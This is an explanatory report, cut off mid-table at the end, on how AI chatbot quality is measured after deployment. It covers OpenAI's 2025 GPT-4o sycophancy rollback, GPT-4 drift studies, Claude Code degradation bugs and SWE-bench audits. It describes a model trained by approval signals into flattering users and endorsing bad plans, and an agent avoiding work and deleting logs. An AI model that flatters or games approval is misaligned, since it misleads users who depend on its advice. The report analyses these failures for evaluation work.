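Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, an objection specific enough to test if the employees' account is right.

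The accounts agree that OpenAI considered holding the update back based on the testers' doubts alone, but launched it because the users in the trial liked it.

- **Thursday 24 April:** The rollout began.
- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout finished.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm.
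- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** The rollback finished, after about 24 hours.

The previous version, released in late March, was a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the one OpenAI was now restoring. Comparing HH with that version would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT had drifted since the winter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

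### How a thumbs-up could reward flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

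Small changes in weighting can matter a great deal. One user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and heard that the idea had potential. Suppose a candid reply to that question scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If w is the weight on approval, then

Reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

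With these invented numbers, the candid reply earns the higher reward when w is below one third. Above that, the flattering reply earns more, and training pushes the model towards flattery on every prompt with the same trade-off.

There is experimental evidence that people rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and reported being 13% more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

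That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot instructed to disapprove. A balanced chatbot might have lost by less, or not at all. Cheng and colleagues also recorded what people said they would do, but didn't check whether they used the chatbot again.

Feedback from a deployed product shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript suggested that a user had actually come to believe something false. But it was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words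 or adopted its value judgments in ways that seemed untrue to themselves, and those transcripts often contained signs of regret. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but users who have just acquired a false belief have no reason to give one.

Approval data does not always push a model towards this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also took a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. The share of disempowering replies barely changed. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the damage came from the balance between signals.

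### Why the A/B test agreed

Random assignment makes an A/B test good at showing that a change caused a difference, but the difference is in whatever the test measures. For thumbs-up ratings, it has three parts:

Measured difference = effect of better answers + effect of flattery + sampling error

Quadrupling the number of users halves the sampling error but does not change the effect of flattery. If HH's answers had been no better than the old model's, but flattery had raised approval by two percentage points, a very large test would still have shown a two-point gain with high confidence. Counting how many users return each day has the same weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. The problem was construct validity, because OpenAI treated a measure of whether people liked the model as a measure of whether it was good for them.

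A short test also misses slow effects. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI said that people had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even ...". Flattery does much more harm when someone asks about leaving a marriage than when they ask for a spreadsheet formula. Suppose careful outside readers rate answers to ordinary requests two points higher after an update and personal advice six points lower. If 5% of conversations are requests for advice, the update raises the average rating by 1.6 points. If that share grows to 30%, the same update lowers the average by 0.4 points.

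A team that knows the new mix of conversations can reweight the old results to match it, but only if the old test included some personal advice. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI products in general. In its example, a two-week trial of a coding agent covers routine debugging, but users later adopt the agent for moving code between systems. The trial has no data on the new task, no matter how much it collected.

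### Three failures and the case for overruling the testers

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Adding a sycophancy test addresses this fault, but the company could still miss others that nobody has thought to test for.

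A separate failure was that the new training signal and the A/B test both favoured agreeable answers, so their agreement was weak evidence. The remedy is a measure that does not depend on whether the user was pleased, such as having outsiders judge whether the chatbot endorsed a bad plan.

OpenAI also had no rule for what to do when testers' judgments conflicted with the metrics. Problems with a model's personality did not formally count as grounds for blocking a launch, so the company had to decide how much weight to give the testers' doubts when it already had a popular update ready to ship. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it "the biggest miss" that OpenAI had let tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks.

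There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to launch. The testers were a few model designers, whose taste may differ from that of 500 million weekly users. An engineer can't tell what to fix from "slightly off." People who know a product well often dislike any change to it, and if every such complaint could stop a launch, few updates would ship. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had objected to updates that turned out fine, and we can't infer much about their usual record from an episode that became famous because they were right.

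As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 updates have a serious fault of this kind. Testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones, which makes 40 justified objections and 285 false alarms. An update they object to therefore has about a 12% chance of being faulty. Flattery raises approval, so suppose also that 90% of the faulty updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of the sound ones. Among updates that testers dislike and users like, 36 are faulty and 171 are sound, so the good A/B results raise the chance of a fault to about 17%.

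A one-in-six chance of a fault may well justify delaying an update by a week, though it would not justify cancelling it. If the extra week would reveal the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever a faulty launch would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. That seems likely for a product used by hundreds of millions of people, some of them in distress. Testers' objections can therefore be useful even if they are usually wrong, provided the company investigates them.

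### Blocking launches and measuring sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Proxy measurements or qualitative signals of these problems could be enough, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

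There is no well-known case of OpenAI stopping a release on a qualitative signal alone. That is weak evidence about whether it has kept the promise, because a company has little reason to announce an update it never shipped. The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

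OpenAI did build a sycophancy measure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, shows the offline sycophancy score falling from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B tests worked well here because OpenAI counted sycophantic replies in a random sample instead of asking whether users were pleased.

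However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produces the reward and the later measurements, both can miss the same failures, just as the thumbs ratings and the A/B test did. A model could learn to avoid the effusive praise that the grader recognises and still endorse bad plans in a sober tone. To detect this, people would have to read a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

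Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media provided some independent support. They compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke to the director of the Stanford lab). This is evidence about safety for vulnerable users, which overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same.

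### Counting sensitive conversations

In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychological distress. By October it was publishing estimates of how often they appeared, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its staff had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and how the model should respond. External clinicians reviewed the definitions, and more than 170 helped in other ways, such as writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. OpenAI then used the taxonomies to count cases in real traffic.

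| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Of about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

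Counts of rare events depend heavily on the accuracy of the tool that detects them. Suppose 700 in a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else will flag 630 real cases and 999 false ones, a total of 0.16% of users. If engineers halve the rate of false alarms, the flagged share drops to 0.11%, and an uncorrected chart would show a decline even though the users' condition hadn't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these.

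Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, and pairs of ratings matched in 71% to 77% of cases. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician found half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each found a fifth undesirable. The clinicians still found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the category.

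OpenAI's automatic tests suggest a much larger improvement, though they make a different comparison. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on two new test sets. The score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for handling delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

The company had built these sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates progress. If two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts, the first would score 0% and the second about 90% on a test set made only of the first model's failures. OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies became 65% to 80% less common in real traffic. These estimates are better evidence that the update helped, though they depend on the same taxonomies.

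### Replacing worn-out tests

OpenAI has replaced at least one saturated test set. By August 2025, its models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, such as hate speech or advice on crime, so it introduced harder "Production Benchmarks", made of longer conversations resembling real use, and planned to stop publishing the old set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported results on the newer benchmarks and added tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. These tests count a violation anywhere in the conversation, whereas the standard ones check only the final reply.

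The replacement tests also become less useful over time. The October update scored 0.976 on the emotional reliance set in the first comparison that OpenAI published, which leaves little room for the next model to improve. As with a revised rubric, results on a new set can't be compared with earlier results unless somebody runs the old models on it, as OpenAI did with the August version of GPT-5.

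The measures soon conflicted again. In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the August 2026 update, did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor, but online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

The online result may be right, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But it is reassuring only if it covers enough relevant conversations. At the 2025 rate of 0.05%, a million messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the share of bad replies to those messages rose from 2% to 3%, the experiment would record 15 bad replies instead of 10, a difference chance could easily produce.

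### What A/B tests can still decide

Chou and colleagues work at companies including Netflix, Spotify, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at several universities. Their paper reports views from a 2026 roundtable, so it offers informed opinion about practice and no new experimental results. They still regard experiments as the best evidence of how real people respond to something new. In their view, organisations overuse experiments when they rely on them alone for a decision that needs several kinds of evidence. They disagreed about whether AI products need new evaluation methods or just better use of existing ones.

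An existing method, shadow evaluation, would have suited the April 2025 dispute. The current model and its proposed replacement both answer the same live messages, but users see only the current model's answers. Reviewers compare the two sets of answers, so the score doesn't depend on how much users liked them. Suppose OpenAI had drawn 400 requests for personal advice and asked readers to mark replies that endorsed a plan without good reason, without telling them which model wrote each reply. If the rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, the margin of error on the difference would have been about five points, small enough to confirm the testers' suspicion. Reading all 800 replies at two minutes each would have taken about 27 hours.

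OpenAI has since tried a related method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which replays past conversations through a new model before release to forecast how often it will misbehave. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half in real use, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. The forecasts cover only behaviours that are already on a list, so somebody still has to notice and describe a new fault.

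To measure slow effects, a company can use a holdback, a long A/B test in which a random group keeps the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. The test runs long enough for regret over advice or dependence on the model to appear, and interviews with people in both groups could pick up changes that don't show up in usage figures.

Chou and colleagues also want each measure to have a clear role in decisions. Some measures help developers find weaknesses, and others act as guardrails, so that a rare but damaging failure can block a launch even when average quality improves. A chatbot team could agree before testing to use user preference only to choose between versions that have passed the guardrails. It could also agree that if two or more hands-on testers object, it will run a blind comparison on the kind of conversation that troubled them, with the rate that would block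 the launch set in advance. The testers could then delay an update for a few days, and whether it shipped would depend on the result of the comparison.

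## User complaints that a deployed model got worse: GPT-4 and Claude

Testers raised the doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch, but doubts more often come from users after launch, who complain that a model they rely on has got worse. Such complaints are hard to check because few users run the same task before and after a change, and because people notice more flaws as they get used to a product. The best-known early attempt to measure whether a model had got worse, in 2023, used a flawed test. In 2025 and 2026, complaints about Anthropic's Claude led to the discovery of real faults that the company's evaluations had missed.

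### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI had denied degrading it. Willison (2023) thought people were probably "seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty has worn off". *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June, that OpenAI offered developers.

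They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and submitted the replies directly to the site's automatic judge. It accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

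Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". A model that always said "yes" would score 100%, and one that always said "no" would score 0%. If the numbers had been drawn at random from the test's range of 1,000 to 20,000, the same two models would score about 11% and 89%, because about 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime.

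| Numbers in the test | Model that always answers "yes" | Model that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 250 primes and 250 other numbers | 50% | 50% |
| 500 random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | about 11% | about 89% |

Neither model can distinguish primes from other numbers, but replacing one with the other would still look like a total collapse in accuracy on the all-prime test.

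Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They left out any with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't recognize a number as composite from its last digit alone. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called the numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. Transcripts supported the idea that the models were guessing. In one, the March version listed the divisors it needed to check for 19,997 and then, without trying any, said that none of them divided it.

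The programming score had a different problem. GPT-4's June version put formatting marks around its code, which make the code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this penalised an attempt to be helpful, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The second objection is overstated, since LeetCode's judge does run tests, but badly formatted code fails before its logic can be tested. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a revised version of the paper, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code had improved even though the originally published score fell by four fifths.

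Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that its capabilities had declined. A change in behaviour can still break software that passes the model's replies to another program. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only, and the June version didn't comply. Formatting could also make the model appear to improve. In a system that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March score was low partly because the software couldn't read the model's replies.

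The revised study also has comparisons that don't depend on a lopsided answer key. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness doesn't explain most of the difference. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer moved between right and wrong, then 8.2% of its answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. A user who depended on that 8.2% would have good reason to complain, even though overall accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points.

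### Three server bugs in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some Claude users reported worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating in late August as the reports grew more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

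| Bug | Start | Models and traffic | Symptom | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Worse answers | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
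| Faulty selection of the next word | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic gives the share of traffic affected only for the routing bug, which sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many people, because heavy users send so many. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, somebody who sends 50 has a 33% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the harm was more concentrated, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have repeated problems while another noticed nothing.

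Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small trial groups. These missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers sharply increased the number of misrouted requests. Complaints jumped the same day, but nobody connected them with the change at the time.

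Users' specific examples helped engineers isolate the faults. The word-selection bug was especially hard to isolate because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually had a short piece of code that reproduced the error on Google's AI chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They had first seen the bug in Haiku 3.5. When they later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 also matched it, they rolled back the change there too.

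Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, where they can catch routing errors that a test on a healthy server would miss.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Users complained again the following spring, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the product built around the models. It gives the dates of the changes and the models affected, but not the share of traffic each change affected.

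On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much faster replies on most tasks. The company had measured the loss but misjudged how much users would mind it. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April, after hearing from customers, the company reversed the decision.

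A bug in Claude Code followed on 26 March. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. To make resuming cheaper, engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had less and less record of what they were trying to do as they worked, and users found them forgetful and repetitive.

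The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a fresh session can't trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer, which found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with access to the related code, but not on Opus 4.6.

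Anthropic describes these stale sessions as a corner case, but they can be the norm for an individual user. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

The third change came on 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7. To curb long-winded replies, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On 20 April, the company withdrew the instruction, which had also affected Sonnet 4.6.

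A 3% drop on one evaluation could be chance, and Anthropic reports neither a margin of error nor how many evaluations it ran. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 80% to 77%, a team would need nearly 3,000 tasks for each version of the prompt, or fewer if it tested both versions on the same tasks.

The complaints began about six weeks before this instruction shipped, so they can't originally have been about it. The search they prompted also found a newer fault. A benchmark that called the models directly would have missed all three changes, because none of them affected Anthropic's API, the interface that outside software uses.

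### How an average hides separate faults

In each episode, the faults began on different dates and affected different users. Anthropic says the combined effect in 2026 looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An invented example shows how this happens.

A coding agent normally completes 80% of its tasks. In weeks 2 and 3, a bug cuts this to 60% in resumed sessions, which are 10% of all sessions. In weeks 3 and 4, the agent completes only 50% of tasks in another 5% of sessions, which run on a misconfigured group of servers. In week 5, a new length limit cuts success to 40% on the 4% of tasks that need long replies.

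| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| All complaints | 200 | 232 | 248 | 227 | 235 |
| "It forgets what it was doing" | 10 | 40 | 42 | 11 | 10 |
| "Foreign characters in the reply" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| "It stops halfway" | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 45 |
| Other complaints | 178 | 181 | 176 | 183 | 179 |

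If the team checks 400 random tasks a week, its margin of error is about four points, so even the dip in week 3 could be noise. Total complaints rise by up to a quarter, which might come from new customers or a widely read angry post. But sorting the complaints by symptom and date shows three sudden jumps, two of which later disappear.

The team can now compare the dates with its list of recent changes and test the suspected slice directly. If it tries 100 resumed sessions and 100 fresh ones, the expected gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The fault is clearly visible with half as many tasks as the weekly check uses.

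A team that sorts complaints into 50 kinds will see some of them jump by chance, so a jump is only a reason to run a test. A kind of complaint that the suspected change couldn't have affected can serve as a control.

OpenAI did something similar after users complained in autumn 2025 about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. Engineers changed the feedback command to trace a report to the hardware that had handled the conversation, and were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. They also looked for links between user retention and details such as software version, time of day and type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse in tests, so the company removed them. Reports of replies that switched language mid-sentence led engineers to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of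 sessions.

OpenAI found no single large fault behind the complaints. Part of the explanation was that users were running more sessions long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls as these summaries accumulate. Short evaluation tasks would have missed this decline, however often OpenAI ran them.

### How much weight complaints deserve

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is. Satisfied users have little reason to post, those who do complain may work in unusual ways, and automated systems generate no complaints. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) observed that people working interactively can see a drop in quality and correct it, whereas a drop in an automated pipeline may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

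Complaints also prompt more complaints. One GitHub complaint about Claude Code drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. People who read such a thread may blame the model for a failure they would have ignored a week earlier. The total number of complaints therefore doesn't show how many users noticed a problem independently.

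Yet complaints gave the earlier warning in both Claude episodes. In 2025, about four weeks passed between the first reports and the first rollback. In 2026, users began complaining in early March, and Anthropic removed the last of the three causes on 20 April. Its usual metrics did not flag a problem in either case. These dates may slightly overstate how early users noticed the problems. Some people complain about every model at any time, and in early August 2025 the only known bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so some of the early complainers may have been right by luck.

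Complaints don't always prove that a model has a fault, but a company can investigate them before denying one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. The most useful complaints contained details engineers could act on, and Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

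Numbers cited to support complaints need the same scrutiny. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These are small differences between separate models, so they are weak evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

### What users found in their own logs

Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed the GitHub complaint on 2 April 2026. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 actions, mostly from low-level programming projects. Claude itself wrote the report. One of its measures was how often the agent read files before changing them.

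| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

This turns a vague complaint ("it got lazy") into something a team can count. The count is also more convincing than a rating, because the logs recorded the agent's actions whether or not the user was annoyed.

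The report's explanation is weaker. It linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. He named two other changes that could have affected how long the model thought. On 9 February, the default became for the model to set its own thinking length, and the switch to medium effort followed in early March.

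InfoQ says the reported symptoms align closely with the causes in Anthropic's postmortem, but the dates fit less well. Most of the fall in reading came in February, before any of the three changes. The logs end on 1 April, so they include less than a week of the reasoning bug and none of the length limit. The change of 9 February fits the timing better, although Anthropic doesn't count it as a fault. The work may also have changed, as the user went from running one to three sessions at once in February to ten or more in March. Most of January's logs were missing because Claude had deleted them.

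Another measure in the report has no fair baseline. The user wrote a script to catch phrases the agent used to avoid work, such as "should I continue?", and it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March. The report gives the earlier count as zero, but the user built the script in response to the bad behaviour and added phrases as incidents occurred. Running the finished script on February's transcripts would give a better comparison.

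The analysis also tested a popular theory that Claude got worse during US working hours. After 8 March, the estimated amount of reasoning was about 18% lower outside those hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

### Public tracking after release

Several developers now track models publicly so that future complaints can be compared with a baseline. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* records the daily share of coding tasks that each agent completes, with a 90% confidence interval. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, which began testing Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after the model's release.

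To screen questions for LiveNerf, its developer asked Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 exam and mathematics questions four times. The model got roughly 97% of them either always right or always wrong, which makes them little use for detecting small changes. The project kept 78 that the model sometimes missed and asks the same ones every day. Accuracy was 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the ten after that.

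Neither later figure met the project's preset threshold for a change. But the 95% confidence interval for the last change, a fall of 1.5 points, runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of two, so a modest decline is still possible. NinjaHawk also runs the questions through a fixed version of Claude Code, which keeps the test consistent but could miss a fault introduced in a later version, as the reasoning bug may have been. A tracker could run a fixed version and the current public one side by side. If only the current version's score falls, the program is the likely cause, and if both fall, the likely cause is the model or its servers.

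Exam questions also don't test sessions that someone resumes after a break. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) proposes collecting ratings from developers at work instead. They take about ten seconds to rate the code and say how many corrections it needed, and a public dashboard sorts the pooled answers by tool, programming language, type of task and size of project. Unlike a complaints thread, this records good sessions too, so it can show whether the share of bad ones has risen. The raters are still volunteers, and more of them may join after a widely shared complaint. Comparing only people who were already rating before the complaint spread would exclude the newcomers, but the complaint could still affect the ratings of those who had read it.

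## Expert audits of the SWE-bench coding benchmarks

Tracking a model over time only works if the test questions are sound, and many questions in SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks for coding agents, were flawed. Since 2024, engineers have repeatedly read through the tasks after seeing suspicious scores. Their findings led them first to repair the benchmark and later to abandon two versions of it.

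The first version of SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and drew its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report faults or request features by opening an "issue", and developers respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
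2. The agent edits the code. Its set of edits is called a patch.
3. The benchmark runs two sets of tests, which the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes on the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch. The other set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else.
4. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Scoring takes little work and is repeatable because nobody has to read the patch. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The test required the software to warn that the setting was going to be removed, in exact words the developers settled on after the report,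 so an agent that made the setting work would have failed.

### The first audit

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to estimate how well its models could work autonomously, and suspected that faulty tasks were making them look weaker than they were. It worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from at least one developer.

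They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons, which left about 540. It kept as many of the harder ones as it could and drew the rest at random to make SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks.

Removing a task after one objection was deliberately cautious. If each developer wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, a panel of three will throw out 27% of them. The 61.1% is therefore probably an overestimate of the share of tests that were unfair.

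GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise may have come from an easier mix of tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the audit had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

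### Reading the tasks that models kept failing

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The scores alone could not show whether the models were nearing the limit of their ability or the remaining tasks were impossible.

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

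| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
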